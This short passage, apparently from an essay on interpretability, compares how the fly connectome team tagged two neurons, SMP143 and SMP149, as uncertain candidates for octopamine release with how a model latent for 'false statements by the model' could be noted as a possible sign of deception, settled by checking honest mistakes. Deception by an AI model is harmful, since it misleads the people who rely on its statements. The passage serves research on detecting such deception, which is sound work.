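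Scheffer and colleagues used a notes field for labels they suspected but could not confirm. Two types of fly neuron looked like cells known to release the signalling chemical octopamine, but the match was uncertain. The researchers gave them the neutral names SMP143 and SMP149 and noted that they were candidates for octopamine neurons. A latent could likewise have the plain label "false statements by the model", with a note that it is a candidate for deception. The note should also include a test that would settle this, such as checking whether the latent stays inactive when the model makes an honest mistake.
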